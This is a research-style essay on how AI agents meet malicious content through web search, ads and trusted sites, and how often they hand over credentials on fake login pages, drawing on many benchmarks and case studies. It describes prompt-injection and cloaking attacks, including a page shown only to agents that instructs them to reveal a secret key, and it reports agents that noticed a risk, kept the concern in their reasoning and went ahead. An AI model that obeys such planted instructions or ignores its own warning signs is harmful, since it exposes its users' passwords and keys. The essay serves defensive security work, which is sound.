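The server can then send agents a page that no human visitor sees. Zychlinski, who works at the software security company JFrog, built an internal test site with documentation for programmers. People saw the ordinary documentation, but when the server detected an agent, it sent a page with instructions to authenticate using a secret key stored on the user's computer, including the command that would display the key. The attack succeeded against Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with all three models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

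This shows only that the attack can work. Zychlinski does not say how many times he ran it or how often the server mistook a person for an agent, and Cursor may be easier to recognise than an agent that works in the user's own Chrome. He tested the attack on a private site, reports no real attack of this kind, and leaves the question of how common agent-only pages already are to future research. Gootloader and the Notepad++ ads did use cloaking in real attacks, but to show the malicious page only to likely human victims.

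Cloaking that shows malicious pages only to humans may accidentally protect some agents. The Notepad++ attackers sent bots and researchers to the genuine site, and an agent running in a data centre resembles those visitors. An agent in the user's own browser, on a home connection, would probably get the malicious page because it looks like a human visitor. Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with humans. This would make them harder to single out, but it would also expose them to more of the malicious pages that criminals already make for people.

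### What the platforms catch

According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, and it suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, down from more than 39.2 million the year before. It associates 602 million of the ads and 4 million of the accounts with scams. The largest category, at 1.29 billion ads, was abuse of the ad network, the policy that bans cloaking. The fall in suspensions could mean fewer bad advertisers, fewer mistakes or weaker enforcement. Google says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80 per cent.

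Google also says that it stopped over 99 per cent of these ads before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the 8.3 billion ads that Google caught, so it doesn't show what share of all malicious ads gets through. By that figure, up to 83 million of the ads it caught ran before Google removed them. Most of those were probably unrelated to phishing, since the total also covers areas such as gambling, alcohol and copyright.

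Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* describes how the company's AI models screen ads using signals such as account age and campaign patterns. By the end of 2025, the models reviewed most new responsive search ads (a common text ad format) as soon as advertisers submitted them. Instant review should stop many crude fakes, but it is less effective against cloaked pages and pages that attackers swap after approval. For those, Google relies partly on user reports, and it acted on more than four times as many in 2025 as in 2024. The fake Claude documentation came down because Foley was suspicious enough to decode a command and report the ad. An agent that followed the instructions or moved on to the next result would not have reported it.

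Removal may also be temporary. OpenAI had taken down the fake "Plus 5.6" by 25 September 2026, and a nearly identical one appeared two days later. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs by December, which would end this version of the trick, but attackers could still use other trusted domains.

None of these figures gives the probability that an agent's search will return a malicious result. For ads, estimating it would require the share of similar searches in which a malicious ad appeared. Google could count the searches that showed ads it later removed, because it keeps records of when ads run. But its safety report counts ads rather than the times people saw them, and does not separate search ads from other ads.

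## How an agent chooses which result to open

Google's counts of removed ads don't measure how often a search returns something malicious. AIR Research Lab, part of the security company AIR Security, has measured this for coding agents, which write and run software and often search the web for error messages, packages and documentation. Its WebSec Benchmark, released on 23 November 2026, covers only what the search returns. The evidence on whether an agent then opens a malicious result comes mostly from shopping experiments and staged tests.

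### How often a search returns something malicious

AIR sent 4,719 queries to eight search APIs, including Brave, Perplexity, Tavily and Firecrawl. Faisal (2026) reports in *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* that the APIs returned more than 282,000 results, and that 534 searches produced content already known to be malicious. Every API returned some malicious content, in 0.8 per cent of searches at the best provider and 2.2 per cent at the worst. If AIR sent every query to every API, the 534 searches are 1.4 per cent of 37,752, which fits that range. AIR also counted 1,026 occasions when an API returned "malicious or risky" content, a looser category.

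The queries contained nothing suspicious. AIR started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed real problems in software on GitHub. It picked the 850 sessions with the most searching and wrote 50 plausible queries for each. Faisal does not explain how AIR reduced the resulting 42,500 queries to 4,719. If the selection favoured topics that attract a lot of malware, the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary coding work. However, the rates count only content already known to be malicious, so they miss anything not yet identified.

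AIR fetched each page twice, once as an AI agent and once as a browser, to catch sites that show agents different content. This could begin to answer Zychlinski's question about how common agent-only pages are, but Faisal doesn't report how many pages differed.

Nobody outside AIR can check the figures for now, because the query set and the scanner are not public. AIR also has a commercial interest in a high exposure rate. Its software screens the instructions, tools and data that reach an agent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026). I trust the order of magnitude more than the ranking of providers, which uses AIR's own index. Firecrawl scores 21.59 on that index and You.com 5.02, a fourfold gap, although their exposure rates differ by less than a factor of three.

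One of AIR's cases was a page built to rank first for searches about cryptocurrency projects. It linked to a repository known as SolanaCry. A month earlier, *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, 2026) had reported that the malware gave attackers remote access to developers' Windows computers.

The closest figures for login pages come from Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retail brands, with questions such as "How do I access my {brand} account online?", and collected 2,905 answers with 20,706 links. It found malicious links in 1.7 per cent of the answers, and 0.28 per cent of all the links were malicious. The malicious links led to live pages under an attacker's control, unlike the unregistered domains in Netcraft's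 earlier test. Perplexity returned the most malicious links.

Netcraft's rate is close to AIR's, but this may be a coincidence because the questions differ and an assistant has already filtered the results it cites. Netcraft tested only some of the largest brands, and results were worse for smaller banks in its earlier test.

The two Netcraft percentages imply roughly 58 malicious links across 49 answers, with about seven links in an average answer. If those 49 answers were of average length, an agent that picked a link at random from one of them would open a malicious page about one time in six. An agent that checks addresses should do better than this baseline, but one that always opens the first link could do much worse if the malicious link tends to come first.

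### Exposure over many searches

A rate of 1 or 2 per cent sounds low, but an agent can run dozens of searches in a day. Let p be the probability that a single search returns at least one malicious result. The agent gets through one search without exposure with probability 1 − p. If the searches are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one exposure in n searches) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

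With AIR's lowest and highest rates, the formula gives:

| Searches | p = 0.8% | p = 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 8% | 20% |
| 50 | 33% | 67% |
| 200 | 80% | 99% |

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that searches are independent, which is probably wrong. An agent fixing one bug sends several similar queries, which return many of the same pages. If the first search was clean, the next few probably are too. In the extreme case of 50 identical searches with identical results, the chance of exposure stays at 0.8 per cent.

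Differences between users have a similar effect. Suppose a tenth of all agents work on a topic where 20 per cent of searches return something malicious, and the rest work on topics where none do. The average rate is 2 per cent, for which the formula gives a 64 per cent chance of exposure after 50 searches, but only a tenth of the agents can ever be exposed. The table is therefore better read as an upper range for a typical agent, and it will be badly wrong for one that works all day on a topic such as cryptocurrency software.

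An agent that logs in to the same five services every morning is an even worse fit, because it repeats the same few queries. Ads complicate this, because the ads shown for a query may change within an hour.

Exposure is only the first of the three factors in the chance of theft. A coding agent that receives a malicious result among seven or eight others may never open it.

### Which agents see the ads

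A malicious search ad can reach an agent only if the agent loads a results page that includes ads, and search APIs often omit them. In *Best web scraping API for AI agents in 2026*, Kalzanauskas (2026) describes the search service of his own company, Decodo, as returning unpaid results and top stories. An agent that relies on a service like this would not have received the sponsored entry in SquareX's Salesforce demonstration. For the same reason, AIR's exposures presumably came mostly through unpaid results.

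A browser loads search ads with the rest of the results page unless something blocks them. The ads are mostly text, so even an agent that reads only the DOM would normally receive them.

Search APIs also differ in how much choice they leave to the model. Kalzanauskas notes that a search-only API returns links and snippets, so the agent must make a separate call to read a page. The model chooses a page based on its title, snippet and address, and for a malicious result the attacker wrote the title and snippet. Other services return the text of the pages themselves, so the model receives the attacker's text without first choosing a result.

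An agent that avoids ads can still choose a phishing site. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity suggests a phishing site mimicking an Antigravity resource*, a user describes asking the chat in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, for the product's official support site. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave a link to what the user identified as a phishing site, whose domain contained the product's name and ended in .help. When challenged, the model replied that it had used its web search tool. This is one unverified report, and a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what it did. But the mistake is easy to understand, because many companies run support sites on separate domains and a model's training data is likely to contain little about a new product.

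### Position and the "Sponsored" label

SquareX's single run can't show whether the agent chose the ad for its position or its wording. To separate the two, an experimenter has to test the same entry at different positions on the page, with and without the ad label.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose products from a mock online marketplace, randomising each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels. Because the same product appeared in different positions, they could measure how position affected how often agents bought it. All the models favoured the top row, but the column they favoured varied by model. They were less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored and more likely to choose those endorsed by the marketplace.

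When an attacker buys the top ad, its position makes an agent more likely to open it, but its label makes the agent less likely to. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model, since the size of the position effect varied between models.

It is also unclear how well findings from shopping tasks apply to login searches. Several products in a marketplace can be reasonable choices, so position may act as a tie-breaker. A search for the Salesforce login page has one right answer, and a model that knows it doesn't need a tie-breaker. If the model has never heard of the brand, as might happen with a regional credit union, several results could look reasonable, as they do in shopping. I therefore expect position to matter most for small brands, but nobody seems to have tested this guess on login searches.

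Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, studied how agents based on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to ads when booking hotels. The agents neither ignored the ads nor systematically avoided them. They responded more to keywords and structured data, such as prices and availability, than to the pictures and emotional appeals that advertisers aim at people. A phishing ad for a login page is almost all keywords (the brand's name, the word "login" and an address), which is roughly what these agents responded to.

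Both studies are evidence that agents don't skip ads by default, but they used models from 2025 or earlier and neither involved a malicious ad. Neither measured how often agents click an ad placed above a genuine login page.

### Ads written to attract an agent

An attacker can also write the ad to target agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdInject*, an attack that reaches the agent through ordinary advertising space on a website. Their attacker can't change the site's code and doesn't know the agent's model or the user's task. The ad is static, so it can't adapt to the agent. These limits make the attack more realistic than earlier ones in which the attacker could edit the page freely.

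The attack uses an ad worded to mislead the agent into clicking, for instance by making the ad look necessary for the task. A second AI model analyses the website where the ad will run, predicts what visitors are likely to want there, and works those predictions into the ad's text. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 60 per cent in most of their scenarios and close to 100 per cent in some.

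These numbers are high, but they were measured with ads optimised against agents on test websites. The ads' wording also resembles prompt injection more than a plain copy of a brand's ad, so a filter that looks for text addressed to agents might catch some of them.

A search advertiser who buys the keyword "salesforce login" already knows what the searcher wants, whereas Wang and colleagues had to infer the user's intention from the surrounding website. That makes the search advertiser's job easier, but the search page also lists the genuine site, and the search engine reviews the ad and restricts its format. The AdInject rates could therefore be too high or too low for search ads.

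### When the model reads every result

Some agents never choose a link, because the search tool gives the model the text of the top pages. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when one of those pages is unreliable. It cites a real case in which a developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and he lost about $2,500.

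For each test, Dong and colleagues ran an ordinary query through Google, took the top five results with their page text, and appended one unreliable page written by an AI model. They made 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: prompt injection, harmful output, biased content, hidden advertising and misinformation. An agent failed if its final answer showed the bad outcome the case was designed to produce, such as repeating a false claim. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers against a checklist, and human reviewers agreed with more than 95 per cent of its judgements. The agents did not click on anything or type a password.

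Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in three kinds of surrounding software. In the simplest, the software searches for the user's exact words and gives the model the results. In the second, the model decides when to search, up to three times. The third, a "deep research" design, splits the question into several queries and reviews what it has found before answering. With GPT-4.1-mini, the failure rate was 90.5 per cent in the simplest design (the highest in the study), 77.8 per cent when the model ran its own searches and 57.4 per cent with deep research. The safest combination the researchers single out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, failed in 4.6 per cent of runs.

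The differences between models are the most useful finding, because every model faced the same bad pages. The absolute failure rates are less informative, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, behaved well without the bad page but was misled by it. This sensibly discards cases that could never work, but it also selects for pages that mislead models. Failure rates rose when they selected cases with a stronger model instead. They warn against reading the rates as an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

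The cases also concern events after the models' training ended, so the models could not rely on memory. Many login searches are easier, since a model has usually seen salesforce.com thousands of times in training. The test was lenient in other ways, with only one bad page, which came last in the list and appeared only in the first search.

More searching made agents safer, partly because each further search brought in clean pages that could outweigh the bad one. GPT-4.1-mini failed in about 74 per cent of runs whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches, apparently because it stopped early. When it was forced to use all its searches, the failure rate fell to 50 per cent with three and 37 per cent with nine. A real attacker who has poisoned a topic may also appear in the later searches, which would reduce the benefit. More searches also give an agent more chances to meet a malicious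 result, even if, on this evidence, they make it less likely to be taken in by a single bad page.

Models resisted prompt injection relatively well, and GPT-5 never fell for it when running its own searches. Of the five risks, models did worst with misinformation, where the page contained no instructions, only false statements that were hard to verify. A copied login page is closer to misinformation, so a model's good score on prompt injection is little reason to expect it to pick the right login page.

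### Pages that vouch for themselves

An attacker can also add text that supports the false claim. In 2026 Zscaler tested 26 models on pages from two campaigns. One page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text claiming that the site was authoritative. This page misled two of the models, but it misled none when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

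This fits the idea that comparison protects an agent, which would matter a good deal for search because a results page normally includes the genuine site. The second condition is therefore more realistic for an agent that searches for a well-known brand, while the first is more like an agent whose search tool returns a single recommended link. But the whole difference between the conditions comes from two models changing their answers. Comparison also requires the agent to look at both sites, which SquareX's agent did not do before it logged in.

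The other campaign used a page for a fake Python library, a package of ready-made code, and led four of the 26 models to pay. A fake login page always has a genuine counterpart that an agent can look for and compare, but a fake library may not, so the agent may have to judge the page without a comparison.

Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but two and four out of 26 are fairly low counts. They are counts of models, so they don't give the probability that any one agent will fail. A company that uses one of the four models that paid is at risk however well the other 22 did.

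### Links from trusted sites

An agent can reach a malicious page that does not appear in the search results by following a link from another site. In a Columbia University study, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published Reddit posts linking to malicious sites. Agents that came across the posts while carrying out ordinary tasks followed the links.

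Reddit ranks well in search results, and anyone can post there, so the attacker gets a prominent place without buying an ad or hacking a website. The agent makes no obvious mistake in opening the result, which is a real Reddit page at Reddit's real address and would pass a check against a list of known sites. The attacker's address appears one click later, when the agent has stopped comparing search results and is following what looks like a recommendation. The agent may also be less likely than a person to remember that a stranger posted the link.

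Li and colleagues wrote the posts themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often agents encounter such links in ordinary use. Counting malicious addresses in search results would also miss this route, because the address in the results belongs to Reddit.

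## What agents do on a fake login page

Published tests differ widely on how often agents give up passwords or other private data after opening a fake login page. In the ScamWorld benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that agents fell for 7 per cent of credential phishing attempts. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents typed private data into a fake login form in 86 per cent of runs. The two experiments used different models, pages and tasks, and defined failure differently.

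### From 7 to 86 per cent

Scam sites are short-lived, so Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 of them, in 26 languages, from live pages and web archives and hosted the copies themselves. They also rebuilt 53 legitimate sites, because an agent could avoid every scam by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Each run starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. The agent receives a screenshot, the address and a list of page elements, and can take up to 60 actions.

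Every scam site in the study has a "key red flag", a sign of the fraud that appears before the agent can do anything harmful. On one rental site, it is a statement that the deposit does not count toward the rent. About half of the sites already had such a sign, at least in part. The researchers added one to the rest because many scams look normal until the goods fail to arrive, and an agent could not detect those from the page alone.

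A run counted as deceived if the site's log recorded the harmful last step, such as a payment or a submitted login. The share of runs deceived ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with four other models in between. All six completed at least 94 per cent of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they did not avoid scams by refusing tasks in general.

The rates depended heavily on what the site asked for. Agents took the last step in 28 per cent of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2 per cent of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The 7 per cent figure is for sites that the researchers classed as credential phishing. They labelled the type of fraud and the last step separately, so some of those runs may have ended in a payment instead of a stolen password. The rate for credential phishing ranged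 from 4 to 10 per cent across models. With 47 such sites, that gap is about three sites, too few to rank the models.

In some tasks, the user's instruction contained a password, a one-time code or a recovery phrase (the list of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet). No agent in the study submitted any of these. This is the study's most reassuring result, because SquareX's agent did submit the Salesforce password. But it comes from a few hundred runs at most, because relatively few of the 363 sites ask for these secrets.

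Guo and colleagues cloned 80 pages from real websites in Mind2Web, a collection of everyday web tasks, and kept 1,175 tasks that go with them, such as finding or comparing information. None of the tasks included an instruction to log in. The researchers gave each clone a pop-up that presented login as a necessary step. One button led to the attacker's login page and another closed the pop-up. A language model wrote the pop-up's text to suit the page, without knowing the task, and the researchers accepted a version once two test models had both chosen the login button.

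The agent's background information for each task included invented private data. Browser Use agents, tested on four models, clicked the login button in 93 per cent of runs and typed some of the private data into the attacker's form in 86 per cent. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate ranged from 68 to 89 per cent across Browser Use and two other frameworks.

Three other studies report failure rates between these extremes for at least some models. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 91 scam sites the researchers had built. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a test called AgentBait to run five agent frameworks on GPT-4o through 500 tasks on pages with deceptive prompts. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having a user ask them to log in at an address the user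 supplied.

| Test | What the agent faced | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues | Rebuilt phishing sites with a visible warning sign | Harmful last step in the site's log | 4–10% |
| CredLeakBench, Ahmed and colleagues | Login page with a wrong address or insecure connection | Account data submitted | 20–77% |
| AgentBait, Wu, Hong and colleagues | Simple page with a deceptive request for sensitive data | Matching entry in the agent's action log | 50–65% |
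| Roy and colleagues | Scam sites built by the researchers | Critical data reached the attacker | 55–93% |
| LoginTrap, Guo and colleagues | Cloned page with a pop-up urging login | Private data typed into the form | 86% on average |

### What the tests counted

LoginTrap counts an attack as successful once the agent types private data into the form, even if the agent never submits it. This is reasonable because a page can record what a visitor types before the visitor submits it. ScamWorld counts an attack as successful only if the site logs the completed step, so an agent that typed private data and then backed out would count as a failure in LoginTrap but not in ScamWorld.

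The studies also count different kinds of data. Guo and colleagues count any sensitive information from the task's background, not only passwords. Roy and colleagues count what they call critical data, such as a US social security number, a payment card or a password. In AgentBait, the 56.4 per cent average for sensitive data covers information such as identity and card numbers. An agent might give its user's card number to a shop more readily than a password to a login page, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of password theft.

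Controls on legitimate sites are another weak point. Roy and colleagues ran their models on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information, report zero leakage, and conclude that the agents were not filling in every form. The zero is hard to interpret. If leakage means that data reached an attacker, a site without an attacker will always score zero. But if the zero means that the agents withheld the data, they failed ten legitimate requests. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing every fake login page with a genuine one and counting how often the agent submits nothing on the genuine page. When the user asked the agent to log in, the seven models failed to submit a form on 0.1 to 13.7 per cent of the genuine pages.

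The SCAM benchmark from the password-manager company 1Password scores behaviour more broadly. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* describes 30 office scenarios, such as an employee reading email before a meeting, with traps that include phishing links and domains one character away from the real one. In the February 2026 results, eight models ran each scenario three times, and their safety scores ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The score also depends on whether the agent warned the user, so a score of 92 per cent does not mean that 8 per cent of runs leaked a password.

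Every model also had at least one "critical failure" in every run, but this doesn't show that all eight models typed a password into a phishing page. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes with passwords buried in them, and every model forwarded them without a warning. 1Password counts sharing secret keys by email as a critical failure, so this scenario alone could account for a failure by every model in every run.

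### Older and newer models

The studies with the highest failure rates used older models. Wu, Hong and colleagues used only GPT-4o. LoginTrap added Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Roy and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. ScamWorld's six models are all newer than these. In the SCAM benchmark, where every model faced the same traps, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of GPT-4.1 did worst, and a then-new Claude model did best.

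Newer models can be more likely than older ones to fill in a fake login form. In LoginTrap, the older GPT-4o clicked the fake login button about as readily as the other models, but it often left the form incomplete, stopped early or went back to the original task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually filled in the form. Guo and colleagues suggest that once an agent has accepted the false premise, being good at completing tasks makes the attack more likely to succeed.

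Model generation also can't explain the gap between ScamWorld and CredLeakBench, because GPT-5.6 Luna appears in both. It was the safest model overall in ScamWorld, where it fell for 6 per cent of the credential phishing. In CredLeakBench, it submitted account data to 49.9 per cent of the fake pages when the user asked it to log in. The rate was 19.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 31.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, had rates of 66.5 and 76.7 per cent.

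These averages include runs in which the agent had received security advice. Without that advice, GPT-5-mini leaked in 71.9 per cent of cases, compared with its average of 45.8 per cent. A model that rarely leaks on one set of fake pages can therefore leak often on another, and the difference must come from the pages and the tasks.

### Warning signs and perfect copies

The sites in the ScamWorld benchmark gave agents a lot of content to judge. One investment site, for example, promises a return of 8,000 per cent after 450 days and shows an invented endorsement by Elon Musk. When agents flagged a site, they nearly always cited the page's content, and only 3.2 per cent of their warnings cited the address alone. When Wu and colleagues hid the address from three of the models, the deception rate rose by just 2 percentage points.

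On an exact copy of a login page, the address may be the only warning sign. If agents mostly detect scams from the text, ScamWorld's low rates may not carry over to such pages. In support of this, ScamWorld reports that a plausible domain under the site's own brand more than doubled the odds that an agent would be deceived. But the test with hidden addresses pooled all kinds of fraud, so it doesn't show how much the address matters on login pages in particular.

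The planted signs explain only part of the agents' caution. Of the 1,700 runs in which agents stopped and warned the user, 817 ended before the decisive evidence appeared, so something else, perhaps the general look of the site, had made the agents suspicious. Fabricated reviews and trust seals may have contributed, since some appeared only on the scam sites. Removing them reduced detection by 5 points, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

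Ahmed and colleagues come closer to testing the address alone. They invented 15 services, including banks and shops, and gave each a domain and a page template. Each fake version uses one of eight tricks, such as a one-letter misspelling, a different domain ending, similar-looking characters from another alphabet, or the service's name in front of an unrelated domain. On the misspelled domains, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in three of 32 cases (9.4 per cent) when the user asked it to log in. So a strong model can often spot a wrong address on an otherwise ordinary page.

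The same model leaked the password in 90.6 per cent of cases where the address had the right domain but the connection was unencrypted. Someone on the same network can read a password sent this way, so the benchmark counts entering it there as a leak. This danger is real but differs from that of a fake page on a lookalike domain. The eight tricks appear equally often, so leaving this one out would lower the model's overall rate from 31 to about 23 per cent.

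The services in CredLeakBench are fictional, so the models can't know their addresses from training, and in many runs nothing else gave them the official domain. The test is therefore more like logging in to an obscure credit union than to Salesforce, and its rates are probably too high for well-known brands.

Knowing the right address may not help an agent much. Wu, Hong and colleagues varied whether the deceptive page contradicted the agent's background information. In some cases, the agent had the official domain and the page used a misspelling of it; in others, the page contradicted something else, for example by saying that a normal account had been frozen. When the attacker's aim conflicted with the user's goal, a contradiction lowered the attack's success rate only from 55.4 to 53.4 per cent. When the aim seemed compatible with the goal, the rate fell from 75.2 to 72.4 per cent. GPT-4o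 evidently made little use of the contradictions, but these figures are not evidence about newer models.

### Pages that push the agent to log in

LoginTrap's pop-up is a form of prompt injection, which an ordinary phishing page doesn't need. Guo and colleagues selected the pop-up text for its effect on language models, so the 86 per cent rate applies to pre-screened text. They report no comparison with a plain pop-up that only offers a login, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed.

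With Browser Use, all 80 pages succeeded at least once in nine attempts (three tasks, each run three times). This measure may matter more than the average success rate to an attacker with many visitors, but it is more generous because one success in nine is enough. An attack that works 20 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^9) of succeeding at least once in nine independent attempts.

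Roy and colleagues tested the style of the attack using matched pairs of sites that differed in a single feature. It made little difference whether injected instructions were visible, hidden in the page's code or disguised as a system message. Countdown timers and other urgency cues, which work well on people, had no clear effect either. They registered their analysis plan before the runs, which makes these null results more credible. But the study compared one kind of injection with another, so it doesn't show how the agents would have behaved with none.

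In AgentBait, added wording worked best when it fitted the task. The researchers told agents to register for a course and placed an extra request at the end of the form. Without any added wording, the attack succeeded in 55 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 78.4 per cent when the page described the request as the next step in registering for that course, and fell to 48.4 per cent when the page named a different course. The published percentages look like fractions of twelve, which would mean 12 runs for each of the five frameworks, or 60 in total. The rise would then be about 14 runs and the fall only four, so the fall may be noise.

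Apparent authority also made deceptive pages more effective. Pages that posed as a trusted organisation succeeded in 75.8 per cent of runs, and removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" reduced the success rate by an average of 14.3 percentage points. A copied bank login page has this kind of authority without any added text.

### Recognising a scam and going ahead anyway

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues asked the agents to look around the same sites and report whether each was legitimate or a scam. The agents identified 97 per cent of the scams, whereas they had stopped and warned the user in only 75 per cent of runs while carrying out tasks. They also recognised 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them earlier. Depending on the model, they misjudged between none and 9 per cent of the legitimate sites.

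1Password's Jason Meller says in Help Net Security, "Every frontier AI model can identify a phishing page when you ask it to." But the same models entered stored passwords on a fake login page during routine work.

The gap has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. An agent may not look for signs of fraud unless asked, because it is concentrating on the task, or it may notice them and go ahead anyway. Asking "is this a scam?" directs the agent's attention to fraud, so high scores on that question don't prove that it noticed the signs during the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

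The records of the runs suggest that some deceived agents noticed a risk and continued anyway, while others didn't notice one. In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived, it named a specific risk on the site before taking the harmful step. One agent questioned a deposit to a private owner and then paid it. The number seems to rise to 354 if vaguer concerns count too, which still leaves more than a quarter of the deceived runs without any recorded concern. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a user who read just the messages would have missed it.

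Roy and colleagues found the same behaviour with more sensitive data. Even when they told agents to stop and consider whether a site was safe before submitting anything, agents leaked critical data in 35.9 per cent of the sessions in which they called the site suspicious. The rate across all sessions with that instruction was 49.4 per cent, so noticing did help. But some agents noticed too late, including the Llama 4 Scout agent whose remark gave the paper its title, which had already submitted a social security number and card details. If the researchers counted such sessions as recognition, the 35.9 per cent figure overstates how often agents notice first and submit afterwards.

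An agent might also go ahead because it suspects a test and expects no harm. Some of ScamWorld's agents speculated that they were being tested, most often Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 70 per cent of its runs. But leaving out every run that mentioned an evaluation changed no model's deception or detection rate by more than 8 percentage points. Telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible also hardly changed the average, with 77 runs switching from deceived to detected and 61 switching the other way.

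### The user's request as permission

Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that agents treat the user's request as approval for whatever the site demands. On this reading, a user who asks for a rental booking has also agreed to the strange deposit. The agent expressed concern in 354 of the deceived runs, and in 317 of those it cited the user's request as a reason to go ahead.

That number is less decisive when compared with the runs in which agents stopped. In 1,230 of the 1,700 detected runs, the agent pointed out that the request did *not* authorise the site's terms. Agents that paid and agents that refused therefore cited the same sentence. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions. A model may also come up with its stated reason after deciding. If permission were the real cause, a stated budget would probably make agents more willing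 to pay after raising a concern, but the researchers found no clear link.

The explanation fits payments much better than passwords. After raising a concern, ScamWorld's agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs (23 per cent), but in only three of 360 runs involving credentials, card details or wallet access. A user who includes a password in the task and asks the agent to log in has given about as much permission as possible, yet these agents never submitted such a password to a scam site.

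Experiments that vary the user's request are better evidence than the agents' own accounts. In AgentBait, the attack succeeded in 53 to 55 per cent of runs when the attacker's aim conflicted with the user's goal, in 72 to 75 per cent when it seemed compatible, and in 81 per cent when it matched the goal fully. The last category includes tasks in which the user did want to hand over sensitive data, such as a job application that needs an identity number, but the page for entering it was deceptive. The situation is the same when a user asks an agent to log in and the agent reaches a fake login page.

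CredLeakBench compares a requested login with one that nobody asked for. In the second condition, the agent has the user's account details and is told to sort the inbox, where one email links to a fake or genuine login page. Every model leaked credentials less often when no login was requested. The leak rate fell from 31.2 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 49.9 to 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. This seems to strongly support the idea that agents treat a request to log in as permission to enter credentials.

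Part of the drop, however, comes from agents that logged in less often on genuine pages too. Without a request to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 also failed to log in on 88.3 per cent of genuine pages. GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a form on 91 per cent of genuine pages with a request and on 41 per cent without one. Its ratio of fake to genuine submissions barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.50, so the request made it more willing to log in anywhere but not noticeably worse at telling the pages apart. For GPT-5-mini, the ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.25 without a request, which suggests that it judged links from email more carefully than a link from its user.

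The user who asks for the login in this comparison also supplies the address, so two things change at once. Ahmed and colleagues observe that agents seldom check a destination unless prompted and treat a supplied link as authorised. When an agent finds the page through a search, the user has asked for the login but has not supplied an address. CredLeakBench has no condition that matches this, and an agent might be more careful with a link it found itself.

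LoginTrap shows that agents will log in without explicit permission. Most of them did so even though nobody had asked them to. LoginTrap attributes this to the pop-up, which made login look like a required step in a task that the user did want done. Permission could still explain the result if agents treat approval of a goal as approval of anything that seems to lead to it. But then ScamWorld's agents should also have given up passwords, which they rarely did. Training is one plausible reason for the difference. In AgentBait, GPT-4o already refused requests for sensitive data more often than other harmful requests, and developers may have strengthened this reluctance in later models. The CredLeakBench results for recent models suggest that it weakens considerably when the user provides a link and asks the agent to log in.

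### When the agent leaves the password to the user

A password can still be stolen when a product makes the user type it. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, described a test of Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity, in its 2025 paper *Scamlexity*. Guardio's researchers sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. The link in the email led to a real phishing page that had been online for several days, but Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites built into many browsers, had not yet flagged it.

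Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. On the fake page, it prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. The user never saw the sender's address or had a chance to inspect the link. The request for a password came from a tool the user trusted, so someone who would have been suspicious of the email might well comply.

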